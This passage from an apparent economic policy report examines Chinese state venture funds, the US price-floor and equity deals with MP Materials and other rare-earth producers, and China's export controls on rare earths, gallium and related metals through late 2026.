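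This does not show that China paid for its position in rare earths in this way. No study of similar quality seems to exist for that industry, and local residents bore much of the early burden through pollution. A country can also keep its market share more easily after foreign competitors have left. In shipbuilding, the foreign yards that closed had accounted for only 1.6% of world production, so China's competitors could still bid for new orders. In rare earths, several foreign refineries closed or moved to China.

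### Governments as venture investors

China has increasingly replaced grants with investments in company shares, often through government guidance funds. A ministry or local government typically provides part of a fund's money, and the fund's managers raise the rest from banks, state companies and private investors. The managers then buy stakes in start-ups or in other funds. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted 1,741 guidance funds in early 2020. Together, the funds aimed to raise 11 trillion yuan (about $1.5 trillion) but had raised less than half.

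Unlike a grant programme, a fund can reinvest its profits, and private managers may choose companies better than officials do. But local governments have often required funds to invest a certain amount locally, even when better companies were elsewhere. Investment contracts in China also commonly oblige a company or its founder to buy back the shares, with interest, if the company does not list by a set date. State funds that invest on such terms are less patient than American venture capital investors, who normally accept losing their whole investment when a start-up fails.

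Hefei, the inland city that backed the memory maker CXMT, is the most admired state investor. In 2008 it promised to cover much of the cost of a 17.5 billion yuan factory for BOE, a struggling display maker that later became the world's largest producer of LCD panels. In 2020 Hefei and its partners agreed to pay 7 billion yuan for 24% of the main business of NIO, an electric-car maker that was running out of cash, and NIO agreed to base that business in the city. NIO's share price soared, and within a year the company was buying back some of the investors' shares for several times what they had paid.

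New factories brought Hefei jobs, suppliers and tax revenue, and made nearby land more valuable. A venture fund could not gain from its investments in these ways, so the city could reasonably invest on terms that a private fund would refuse. It also sold shares when it could and put the proceeds into other companies, as a venture fund's investors might.

Hefei's success is weak evidence that cities in general invest well. Hefei also lost money on plasma screens, and Wuhan's investment in the chipmaker Hongxin ended without producing any chips. If 300 Chinese cities each made one large bet with a 5% chance of success, about 15 would succeed, and officials elsewhere might mistake their luck for skill. A fair test would count all the bets, but cities seldom publicise their losses.

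### Who wants the government's money

Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu tested how much state money appeals to fund managers in a field experiment published in 2024. They worked with a company that serves China's venture capital and private equity industry. Fund managers rated profiles of possible investors in their funds, and the economists randomly varied the profiles' details, including whether the investor had government ties. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because the organisers would use their ratings to match them with real investors. The managers and investors who took part together accounted for nearly $1 trillion in assets.

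The average private manager preferred investors without government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked state money most. State-owned managers did not share this dislike. Answers to further questions suggested that managers mainly worried about political interference in their decisions. If good managers avoid state money when they can, the government will tend to end up with weaker ones, much as cheap land attracted weaker shipyards.

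The experiment measured the preferences of fund managers, which might differ from those of start-up founders. These preferences may also matter less now than at the time of the experiment, because foreign investors have since withdrawn from much of the Chinese market and state-linked investors supply most of the money for new funds. Managers who dislike the government may therefore have no other source of funding.

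Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found more encouraging results in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), which compared companies backed by government and private venture funds in China. Government funds invested across more of the country and chose AI companies with weaker records, but those companies then grew faster than those private funds chose. Private funds also tended to invest in a company after a government fund had done so, especially if that fund belonged to the government of the company's home town and the company's record was weak.

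Local officials may know things about a company that distant investors do not, and if so, their investment is a useful signal. But a government that owns shares in an AI company may also buy its software or give it access to data, and the company would then grow whether or not the officials had chosen well. A company with a weak record also has more room to improve. The comparison cannot separate these explanations and, as with the shipyards, fast growth does not prove a good return.

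State investment funds make it harder to test the claim about state programmes and venture-backed firms, because a Chinese start-up can easily be both state-funded and venture-backed. Its largest shareholder may be a private venture fund that raised most of its money from a city government and a state-owned bank. If that company came to dominate the supply of a strategic input, supporters of state programmes and of venture capital could each count it as a success.

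China's central government has begun to change the terms on which state funds invest. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to create funds merely to attract companies to their area, and to judge a fund on its overall results so that managers would not fear punishment for every loss. In December 2025 the central government launched the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund with 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) of its own money. The fund is due to invest for ten years and sell its holdings over the next ten, whereas an ordinary venture fund must do both in about ten years.

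A twenty-year fund could in principle own the hypothetical NdPr plant from construction to the end of its 18-year life, without having to sell it partway through. But the new fund is for young companies worth less than 500 million yuan, and it can invest at most 50 million yuan (about $7 million) in each, roughly 1% of the plant's construction cost. It could pay for tests of a better way to separate rare earths, but the refinery would need other funding.

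## American state-backed rare-earth deals since 2025

American officials have gone further than the managers of China's new fund by agreeing to support whole refineries and magnet factories. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to lend money to MP Materials, the current owner of Mountain Pass, buy its shares, guarantee its prices and buy the magnets from a factory that MP had yet to build. The government has since signed or announced deals with several other companies. Some of the largest plants will not open until 2028, so it is too early to judge the policy.

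The Pentagon intervened when MP was in difficulty. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths and magnets, and its new tariffs led MP to stop shipping concentrate there. MP lost its largest customer just as American manufacturers began to worry about their supplies.

### The agreement with MP Materials

The smallest part of the agreement is a $150 million loan for equipment to separate heavy rare earths at Mountain Pass. *Concentrating Risk Without Promoting Resilience* (Deese, Khan and Reese, 2026) estimates the loan's subsidy at only $7 million, which suggests that MP pays nearly what a private lender would charge.

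The Pentagon also paid MP Materials $400 million for preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary shares. They earn 7% a year, which MP adds to the government's holding instead of paying in cash. The Pentagon also received warrants to buy about 11 million ordinary shares at $30.03 each until July 2035. If it used all these rights, its stake would be about 15%, according to the Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*.

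Deese and colleagues estimate that the preferred shares were worth about $200 million less than the Pentagon paid. At 7% a year, compounded quarterly, $400 million grows to about $986 million in 13 years. An investor who wanted a return of 12.5% a year for the risk would pay about $213 million today for that future sum. But the warrants were worth about $560 million, so the government came out $360 million ahead on the shares and warrants together.

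Much of that gain comes from the Pentagon's own guarantee of MP's product prices, which was largely why the company's share price roughly doubled after the deal. However, the estimate may be too low, because the Pentagon can convert its preferred shares into ordinary ones at $30.03. At a share price of $60, the converted shares would be worth about $800 million.

The most expensive part is a price floor of $110 a kilogram for NdPr, which runs for ten years from October 2025. Each quarter the Pentagon compares the floor with a benchmark price, *P*, from the data company Asian Metal. If the benchmark is lower, it pays the difference on every kilogram, *Q*, that MP sells or stockpiles:

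$$\text{payment} = (110 - P) \times Q$$

When the Pentagon signed, the price floor was more than $40 a kilogram above the Chinese benchmark, according to Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025). Prices have since risen a great deal. Griffin (2026), in *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that MP expects to sell about 1,000 tonnes in the last quarter of 2026, at about $100 a kilogram. If the benchmark were also $100, the Pentagon would owe $10 a kilogram, or $10 million. At a benchmark of $60, it would owe $50 million. MP expects a payment of about $8 a kilogram, because the benchmark and its mix of products differ slightly from the simple $100 case.

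When the benchmark is above $110, MP keeps the whole gain until its new magnet factory in Texas, called 10X, is running at full capacity. After that it must give the Pentagon 30% of the excess. On 1,000 tonnes at $150, that would be $12 million.

The last part of the agreement guarantees the earnings of the 10X factory. The Payne Institute describes a commitment to buy 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year for ten years. According to Deese and colleagues, the Pentagon may buy some or all of the output at cost, but can also let MP sell magnets to others. If the factory's yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation fall below $140 million, the threshold given in MP's filings, the Pentagon makes up the difference. If earnings exceed the threshold, MP gives the Pentagon the first $30 million of the excess and half of the rest. For example, if 10X earned $100 million, the Pentagon would pay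 $40 million. If it earned $200 million from outside customers, MP would pay the Pentagon $45 million.

### Estimating the cost

The cost of the floor depends on ten years of NdPr prices, which nobody can forecast. Deese and colleagues used a standard model of commodity prices, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which random shocks push the price away from a long-run level and it then drifts back. In quarterly steps:

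$$P_{t+1} = P_t + k\,(m_t - P_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *m* is the long-run level, *k* the speed of return and *ε* the random shock. If the long-run level is $80, the price is $100 and *k* is 0.2, the expected price next quarter is $96. The three analysts based the size of the shocks on neodymium oxide prices since 2010. They generated 1,000 price paths for each of three scenarios, applied the contract to every quarter and discounted the payments at 4.19%, the yield on ten-year government bonds.

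| Cost to the government | Long-run price grows 10% a year | Grows 6%, then 3% (midpoint) | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | $7m | $7m | $7m |
| Shares and warrants | −$360m | −$360m | +$200m |
| NdPr price floor | $1.1bn | $1.5bn | $2.1bn |
| Magnet earnings guarantee | $100m | $280m | $440m |
| Total, as published | $0.9bn | $1.5bn | $2.7bn |

The price floor of $110 a kilogram is expensive even if prices grow rapidly, because it started so far above the market. A price that begins at $60 and grows 10% a year takes more than six years to reach $110. Price swings also add to the cost. If the benchmark were $90 half the time and $130 the other half, it would average $110, but the Pentagon would pay $20 a kilogram in the low-price quarters and get back only $6 in the high-price ones.

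So far the price has risen faster than in any of the scenarios. The midpoint estimate of the floor's cost is equivalent to about $187 million a year for ten years. At MP's planned output of 6,500 tonnes a year, that implies an average benchmark price of roughly $81 a kilogram. If the benchmark stayed at $100, the floor would cost about $65 million a year, or $0.5 billion over the ten years in today's money. But NdPr prices have risen and fallen sharply before, so one year of high prices is a weak guide to the next nine.

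Total support could equal 15–45% of the value of MP's output under the agreement. At the midpoint, it equals about 90% of MP's investment in its mine, refinery and magnet factories. Deese and colleagues put the comparable figure at 25–33% for Intel's federal grants and tax credits and 17% for Tesla's 2010 loan. These comparisons make the MP deal look somewhat worse than it is, because the price floor also supports ten years of production, while the help for Intel and Tesla went towards construction.

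### One company or a market

Deese ran President Biden's National Economic Council and so has reason to criticize a Trump administration deal, but he and his colleagues accept that the government should bear some price risk. They object to giving one company so much help on terms that no newcomer can get. A rival refiner would have to compete with MP without its protection from low prices. They also argue that owning shares makes the government an investor in the company, when its purpose was to insure the country's supply.

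The proposed alternative is a price-insurance programme that Congress would authorise and any qualified producer of rare-earth oxides could enter. Companies would compete for contracts by offering to accept a lower guaranteed price. Each contract would cover a limited volume, require the company to meet production milestones and provide less support once its plant was running steadily. Congress would cap yearly spending. European governments already use similar contracts to pay for wind and solar farms.

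Competition could save the government money by lowering the price it guarantees. The hypothetical plant discussed earlier returned 10% at a guaranteed price of $81. For a producer of MP's planned size, every $10 off the guaranteed price would save up to $65 million a year.

However, an auction in July 2025 would have had only one serious bidder for NdPr from an American mine. Deese and colleagues concede that their programme would probably have given most or all of its early support to MP. Congress would also have needed time to pass a law, and MP had just lost its Chinese customer. MP's accounts support the case for acting quickly. MP Materials (2026) reported adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of $36.7 million for its mining and refining business in the first quarter of 2026. This included $42.3 million from the Pentagon's price floor, so without it the business would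 have lost money even before those costs were deducted.

The need for speed is a stronger reason for choosing MP than for making the contract so long. The Pentagon could have offered a three-year price floor and then invited bids. But MP would have found it harder to raise money for a magnet factory that opens in 2028 if the floor ended that year.

The floor also makes it much harder for China to close Mountain Pass by flooding the market. At MP's planned output, a price of $60 would cost Washington $325 million a year, which it could easily afford. Refiners without a floor lack this protection, which is the best argument for extending the floor to them.

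### USA Rare Earth and its Brazilian mine

In January 2026 the Commerce Department announced a deal with USA Rare Earth, a listed company that produced very little at the time. Fortune (2026) calculated that the government would receive shares at nearly 31% below the market price. The deal included no price floor, which Fortune saw as a sign that each department was negotiating in its own way. The final agreement uses CHIPS Act money to offer up to $277 million in grants and other incentives and a loan of up to $1.3 billion, according to the Department of Commerce.

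In April the company agreed to buy Serra Verde, the owner of a Brazilian clay mine, for $3 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The mine produces all four main magnet metals. It opened in 2024 after more than $1.1 billion of investment, and an American government development bank has provided $565 million in financing to expand it, according to Mining Technology. Until now most of its output has gone to China, because few refineries elsewhere could separate it.

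Serra Verde has a fifteen-year contract with US SIIE, a company set up by the American government and private investors. US SIIE must pay for everything the mine produces in its first phase, whether or not it takes delivery. Hupp (2026), in *USA Rare Earth (NASDAQ: USAR) starts Serra Verde shipments as cash burn jumps*, reports that US SIIE has $1.55 billion in backing. The Pentagon is investing $750 million, lenders have offered up to $500 million of credit, and the government has agreed to buy at least $300 million of material over five years.

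The contract sets price floors of $110 a kilogram for NdPr, $575 for dysprosium and $2,050 for terbium, and USA Rare Earth keeps 70% of any amount above them, according to MarketBeat. Dysprosium cost $2,100 a kilogram in North America in July 2026, S&P Global reported. At that price, the mine would get about $1,640 a kilogram, before any deduction for separation costs, and US SIIE would keep the remaining $460.

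China's export restrictions have created a large gap between prices inside and outside China. USA Rare Earth says dysprosium oxide costs 14 to 16 times as much outside China as inside, and terbium oxide 6 to 8 times as much. If the dysprosium ratio applied to the July price, dysprosium would cost about $140 inside China, a quarter of the $575 floor. If China lifted its restrictions and the two prices converged, US SIIE would have to keep paying at least $575 for a metal that its customers could buy for far less.

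This risk differs from the one in MP's contract because the Pentagon itself owes MP the difference in price, while Serra Verde depends on US SIIE, a company with limited capital that has to resell what it buys. US SIIE receives a mixed carbonate, so it needs a refinery outside China before it can supply magnet makers.

### Project Vault, smaller awards and Lynas

In February 2026 President Trump announced Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals for American manufacturers. The government's Export-Import Bank is to lend it up to $10 billion, and private investors are to add nearly $2 billion. Manufacturers pay to have materials stored and promise to buy them later at a set price. The stockpile could keep a car factory running through a short supply interruption, but it does not by itself create new refineries. Deese and colleagues point out that it could also bid against European and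 Asian manufacturers for scarce material, while the United States is asking their governments to join a trade zone with minimum prices.

The Pentagon has also offered support to smaller processors. Phoenix Tailings, the start-up with a conditional $500 million loan, can already make 500 tons of metal a year (Francis, 2026, *Why Pentagon is Backing US$500m Rare Earth Processing Push*). The company says this is as much as the American defence industry uses. That is plausible, since the 2,000 tonnes of magnets that Lifton estimated for defence would contain about 600 tonnes of rare earths.

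In March 2026 a Pentagon agency awarded a contract to develop production of samarium and gadolinium, which some weapons need. The Army and the rare-earth processor REalloys have only a non-binding term sheet for a plant on an Army depot in Utah, as Baystreet.ca's *The 75-Year Army Deal That Could Reshape America's Rare Earth Supply* acknowledges despite its excited tone.

A purchasing rule will bar Chinese rare-earth magnets from many American weapons starting in January 2027. It will cost the government little at first and give every non-Chinese producer a customer, though a fairly small one.

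The Pentagon promised the Australian company Lynas about $258 million towards a heavy rare-earth refinery in Texas, but by August 2025 Lynas was warning that it might never build the plant. The two sides had not agreed on who would buy the output. By then Lynas had begun separating dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia, at a refinery that already had staff and customers. It has since announced a price floor, which Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *USA Rare Earth acquires Serra Verde* counts as the industry's second, after MP's and before Serra Verde's. More than one company now has an American-style price guarantee, though each still negotiates its own.

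### Measures in Japan, Europe and Australia

Japan has continued to buy access to foreign plants, as it did with Lynas. In March 2025 a Japanese state agency and the industrial company Iwatani agreed to put €110 million into Caremag, a refinery and magnet recycler in south-western France, in return for some of its heavy rare earths. The French state offered about €106 million. Neither government has to pay for the refinery alone, and Japan obtains heavy rare earths without building its own.

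The European Union has relied more on targets and money for many small projects. By 2030 it wants to process 40% of the strategic raw materials it uses and buy no more than 65% of any of them from a single non-EU country. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to mobilise €3 billion for such projects and test joint stockpiling. This spreads support more widely than the MP agreement, but it leaves most refiners exposed to falling prices.

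Australia, which already lends to would-be refiners, is also setting up a A$1.2 billion reserve that can buy rights to minerals, beginning with rare earths, antimony and gallium. In October 2025 it promised to invest $100 million in Arafura, which had been short of equity funding.

### Output so far

MP is the only company in the American programme that already separates mined rare earths on a large scale. It made 1,018 tonnes of NdPr in the third quarter of 2026, up from 721 tonnes a year earlier, which MP Materials (2025) called a record at the time. For parts of the latest quarter, it produced at a rate of more than 450 tonnes a month.

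| Product and plant | Result by early November 2026 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| NdPr, Mountain Pass | 1,018 t in the third quarter | About 6,500 t a year |
| Dysprosium and terbium, Mountain Pass | First circuits running | About 200 t a year |
| Magnets, MP's existing Texas factory | Product ready to ship to General Motors | Deliveries to Apple from 2027 |
| Magnets, 10X | Under construction | 7,000 t a year, opening in late 2028 |
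| Magnets, USA Rare Earth in Oklahoma | First sales in September | Capacity of 600 t a year |
| Mixed rare earths, Serra Verde | Commercial-scale shipments since October | About 6,400 t of oxide a year by the end of 2027 |

The 200-tonne figure for heavy rare earths comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon-Backed MP Materials to Start Rare Earths Plant in 2026* (2025). MP Materials expects commercial output in the last quarter of 2026, but one of its founders warned that even a small disruption in a separation circuit can have effects for weeks. USA Rare Earth has also separated dysprosium from magnet scrap in Colorado.

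Private money has followed government money. In July 2025, days after the Pentagon deal, Apple agreed to buy $500 million of magnets from MP, and MP sold $650 million of new shares. USA Rare Earth raised $1.41 billion from investors and lenders in the first nine months of 2026. Apple's order is the better sign of demand, because Apple wants the magnets, while investors may have been buying a claim on future subsidies.

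*MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (Lazenby, 2026) reports an unexpected adjusted profit for MP in the third quarter. Higher NdPr prices and a one-off sale of stockpiled heavy rare-earth material helped. USA Rare Earth, by contrast, had an operating loss of $141 million on revenue of $3 million. Its $1.16 billion in cash can cover such losses for a while, but its magnet factory has barely started selling.

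Even if every plant in the table opens on time, the United States will be far from dominant. At full capacity, MP would supply 10–15% of the world's NdPr, and 10X would make 2–3% of the world's magnets. But 10X's 7,000 tonnes would be more than three times what Lifton thinks American defence needs, and about two fifths of total American demand. The programme could therefore secure the military's supply within a few years, while most of the world's carmakers continue to buy from China.

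## What happened when China restricted mineral exports

American officials are paying for new plants because China has repeatedly restricted mineral exports. In 2010 it cut its rare-earth export quota by 37%, from 48,155 tonnes to 30,258. Mines outside China produced only about 3,400 tonnes that year, roughly a fifth of the reduction. The price of neodymium oxide from China rose from about $25 a kilogram in early 2010 to $340 in July 2011.

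In September 2010 Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near islands that both countries claim, and traders reported that Chinese ports had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. People often remember the episode as an embargo, but Chinese officials denied ordering a halt. Gregory's *Critical Mineral Security* treats the episode as undeniable proof that China was willing to use its supply chains as leverage.

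Japan released the captain about two weeks later, so an export halt may have helped China in that dispute, but it cannot explain most of the price rise. The industry ministry had cut the production quota by a quarter in March, and the export cut came in July, both before the dispute began. Prices kept climbing for most of a year after the captain went home. The lower quota and panic buying explain the rise better.

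Prices soon fell, partly because buyers used less. Oil refiners put less lanthanum in their catalysts, and glassmakers reused their cerium polishing powder. Smugglers also made up some of the shortfall. In every year from 2010 to 2013, foreign customs offices recorded more rare-earth imports from China than China recorded exporting. Mines outside China raised their output to 21,200 tonnes by 2016, and by then prices were roughly back to their 2010 level.

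In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about China's export quotas and taxes. China argued that these measures protected the environment and a finite resource. In 2014 the WTO ruled against China, finding that the quotas served industrial policy rather than conservation. China abolished the quotas and taxes in 2015, about four years after prices peaked, so the ruling did little for the manufacturers that had paid those prices. China's later restrictions cite national security, for which trade law has a separate exception, so a similar complaint would be harder to win.

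### Gallium and germanium

In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium, a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and germanium, which comes mostly from zinc refining. In December 2024 it banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony, and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. Akimitsu notes that gallium prices outside China rose sharply.

Gallium should be easier for new suppliers to produce than rare earths. They need no new mine, because the metal is already dissolved in the liquid that alumina refineries process. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc streams could supply five times current gallium production.

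Even so, China made 99% of the 909 tonnes of primary gallium that the world produced in 2025, a slightly larger share than in 2020. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan had earlier stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Any company that adds recovery equipment now risks being undercut in the same way once China lifts its controls.

The ban on sales to American buyers was also incomplete. According to Gregory, the United States imports all its gallium but buys only 19% directly from China. The rest comes from Japan, Germany and Canada, which depend on Chinese raw material. China would have to police those customers as well to cut off American buyers completely.

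A country can quickly end its dependence on imports of a by-product such as tellurium. When China required licences for tellurium exports in 2025, a new recovery operation at a Rio Tinto site in Utah had already turned the United States from an importer of 95% of its tellurium into a net exporter.

### Licences for seven rare earths

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, China began to require export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covers their alloys, their compounds and magnets that contain them. Neodymium is not on the list, but the neodymium magnets in electric-car motors usually also contain dysprosium or terbium, so carmakers needed licences for those magnets.

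Exports fell steeply, and several car production lines in the United States and Europe shut down, according to S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026). Shipments recovered in June and July, though European parts makers complained of unpredictable approvals for the rest of the year. The worst of the shortage was brief, but it affected factories within weeks, far less time than any government would need to build a refinery.

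Licences also let China control exports more precisely than the 2010 quotas did. A quota limits the total and leaves buyers to bid for it, whereas licensing lets officials decide who gets supplies. China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao 2026, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*), even as Beijing limited sales to the United States and, from January, to Japan.

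In August 2026 the United States received 512 tonnes of magnets, 13% less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). Japan received 212 tonnes, down 17%, after a 52% drop in July, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026). Some of these falls may reflect unusually high orders in summer 2025, when manufacturers were restocking.

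Most countries can still buy freely, so they have less reason to pay for alternatives than they would if China restricted everyone. Beijing can also offer easier approvals as a favour. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry said it was ready to keep helping European buyers get licences and asked Europe to help Chinese companies with theirs, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

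### Rules for goods made abroad

In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. They added five rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) and covered processing equipment, technology and some battery materials. They also barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare-earth and magnet projects without permission.

The most ambitious rule, in MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before sending certain goods from one foreign country to another. The requirement applied if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of an item's value, or if the manufacturer had used Chinese rare-earth technology. The listed goods included heat-resistant magnets, parts that contain them, and sputtering targets, which are pieces of metal from which a machine knocks atoms to coat a chip wafer.

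For a $500 motor, the threshold was 50 cents' worth of controlled rare earths, or about a quarter of a gram of dysprosium at the July 2026 price outside China. For a $250 million EUV machine, it was $250,000 worth, or about 120 kilograms of dysprosium. A spare motor for the machine might therefore have needed a licence when the complete machine did not.

The ministry would normally refuse any sale for military use. It would review applications case by case if they involved logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, equipment or materials for making either, or AI research with potential military uses. The newsletter Geopolitechs points out that the chip thresholds are almost identical to those in American chip controls.

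China could not have inspected every foreign factory, but the rule required companies to pass a declaration about Chinese rare earths to each customer. A company that ignored the rule would have risked losing its own supply. Nobody knows how well this would have worked, because China suspended the rule before the parts on foreign-made goods took effect.

### The truce and its deadlines

China suspended its October rules until 10 November 2026 as part of a truce that the two presidents agreed in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. In return, Washington suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of. The law firm Pillsbury notes that China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept its ban on sales to the American military. China's April licensing requirements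 stayed in force.

The two governments described the truce differently. Washington said China would issue general licences for rare earths, which would spare buyers a separate application for each order, but the Chinese announcements did not mention such licences. After another summit in May 2026, the White House said China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, while Beijing's summary left out rare earths. Benchmark Minerals' *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* notes that Washington had dropped its earlier claim that China would "effectively eliminate" the controls.

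On 6 November 2026 American officials were still pressing China to deliver the minerals it had promised, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). Three days later China extended its suspension of the October rules, but only to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States extended its own suspension to the same date in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

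The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but reached no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). On 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The April licences were still in force on 1 December, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

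The truce suggests that China's position gives it bargaining power, since Washington suspended a rule it had published only about a month earlier. But China also had reasons to settle, because Washington had threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. A year later, China had still not persuaded Washington to drop its main controls on AI chips, which *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists among the unresolved disputes.

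### Why lost supply matters more than price

Akimitsu explains the threat with the input's share of a product's cost:

$$\theta = \frac{p\,x}{C}$$

Here *p* is the input's price, *x* is the amount of the input in each product, and *C* is the product's total cost. A 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about *θ*%.

Suppose an electric car costs $40,000 to make and contains $100 of rare earths. A 10% rise in rare-earth prices would add $10 to the cost of the car, and a tenfold rise would add $900, or about 2%. But a lack of rare-earth magnets would stop production.

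In an ordinary market, a carmaker could avoid this by outbidding buyers who need the metal less. Because it cannot outbid anyone for an export licence, it can compete only for material already outside China, which has pushed prices there very high. In July 2026 yttrium oxide cost about 150 times as much outside China as inside, according to *中國稀土禁令發威* (2026), from the Taiwanese site TechNews. Such price gaps make both smuggling and building new refineries more profitable.

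China loses little revenue by restricting rare-earth exports. In October 2026 it exported $82 million of rare earths, a customs category that excludes magnets, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). Its chip exports that month were $39.6 billion. Halting rare-earth exports completely would cost China about $1 billion a year at October's rate, plus any losses from other countries' retaliation.

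A partial restriction may cost even less. Export volume fell 8.7% over the first ten months of 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026), but the value of October's exports was 45% higher than a year earlier. Although the periods differ, the figures suggest higher prices have made up for at least some of the lost volume.

Carmakers could easily afford to stockpile rare earths, since enough for a million electric cars would cost about $100 million. But they need finished magnets in particular shapes and grades, and Chinese officials can refuse a licence for an order that looks like stockpiling.

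### What chips and data centres need

AI accelerators are made mainly of silicon, but the factories and equipment around them use several metals that China controls.

| Material | Use | Available figures |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers for fibre-optic links, efficient power chips | About 30 g in a six-inch gallium arsenide wafer |
| Germanium | Optical fibre | China produces about 60% of the world's supply |
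| Yttrium | Coatings that protect the inside of etching machines | No reliable figure for each machine |
| Dysprosium | Capacitors for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, heat-resistant magnets | One refinery makes the capacitor grade |
| Neodymium | Magnets in hard drives and in the motors that position wafers | Roughly 10–20 g of magnet in a large hard drive |
| Scandium, terbium and others | Sputtering targets | No reliable figure for each wafer |

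Lasers and hard drives need very little of these materials. A six-inch gallium arsenide wafer can hold about 280,000 lasers if each takes up a square a quarter of a millimetre wide. Ten million such lasers would contain about a kilogram of gallium. Even if manufacturers wasted ten times that much, the total would be trivial next to world output of 909 tonnes. At $1,000 a kilogram, the gallium in each laser would cost about a hundredth of a cent. A million hard drives need perhaps 10 to 20 tonnes of magnets, while China made about 260,000 tonnes in 2024.

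A modest stockpile or a small recovery plant could therefore cover the AI industry's needs for some of these materials much more easily than the car industry's. Quality is the harder problem. A trace of the wrong element can ruin a wafer, so chipmakers test a new supplier's material carefully before using it. A stockpile of ordinary dysprosium, for example, would not replace the capacitor-grade material from Neo's former refinery in Wuxi.

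Yttrium is the most immediate concern. *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Japanese officials and trading executives warned in October 2026 that shortages could disrupt semiconductor, car and defence production within months. Japan makes many of the machines and materials that other countries' fabs use, so a shortage there could spread. But the people quoted wanted American help in persuading Beijing, so they had reason to stress the danger. China has also eased supply at times. *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (Smith, 2026) reports that Chinese yttrium exports to the United States rose in July. The shortages have closed car production lines, but no fab is known to have closed because of them.

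### Does using the position destroy it?

Parsons and colleagues expect high prices to bring in new producers and weaken any cartel, as they weakened OPEC. Mining figures since 2010 largely support this, but figures for refining and magnets do not.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths mined outside China | 3,380 t in 2010 | About 120,000 t in 2025 |
| China's share of rare-earth mining | 97% in 2010 | 83% in 2016, 69% in 2025 |
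| China's share of refining (four magnet metals) | 91% in 2024 | 85% in 2025 |
| China's share of magnet production | About half in 2005 | 94% in 2024 |
| China's share of primary gallium | At most 97% in 2020 | 99% in 2025 |

The 2010 shock had lasting effects. Japan's loan kept Lynas in business, and the company became the largest refiner outside China. Manufacturers also learned to use less. According to Akimitsu, each product contains nearly 30% less rare-earth material than in 2010. Akimitsu also cites a US government estimate that doubling the price would cut the heavy rare earths in some magnets by about 43%. Redesigning products takes time, however, so this helps little if next month's shipment fails to arrive.

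Most of the growth in foreign mining did little to weaken China's dominance of refining, because mines in the United States and Myanmar sent their ore to China. China has also recently regained some of its share of mining, which rose from at most 61% in 2020, as implied by Akimitsu's country index of 3,768, to 69% by 2025.

China's refineries kept their position partly because the high prices ended before anyone could plan, build and learn to run a rival plant. Molycorp's plant was still unfinished when prices fell.

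The export restrictions also helped draw customers to China, whose share of world rare-earth consumption rose from 43% in 2004 to 70% in 2014. A refinery that opened in Europe or America after 2010 therefore had fewer customers nearby. In this respect, the restrictions may have strengthened China's position.

The response since 2025 could last longer, because the American price floors will protect some refiners even if Chinese prices fall. China's share of refining fell to 85% in 2025, but this is not evidence of that response, because plants that opened that year were under construction before the April licences. China's new restrictions could at most have led existing refineries to produce more.

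If the IEA's projection is right, China will still refine 70% of the four magnet metals in 2035, ten years after the licences began. Its position in heavy rare earths may last longer, since Gregory puts China's share of production at 99% and attributes this to geology as well as industrial policy. China can probably keep using its position for years before losing much of it, especially if it restricts exports to a few countries at a time and relents before shortages become severe.

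## Chip export controls and the spread of advanced AI hardware

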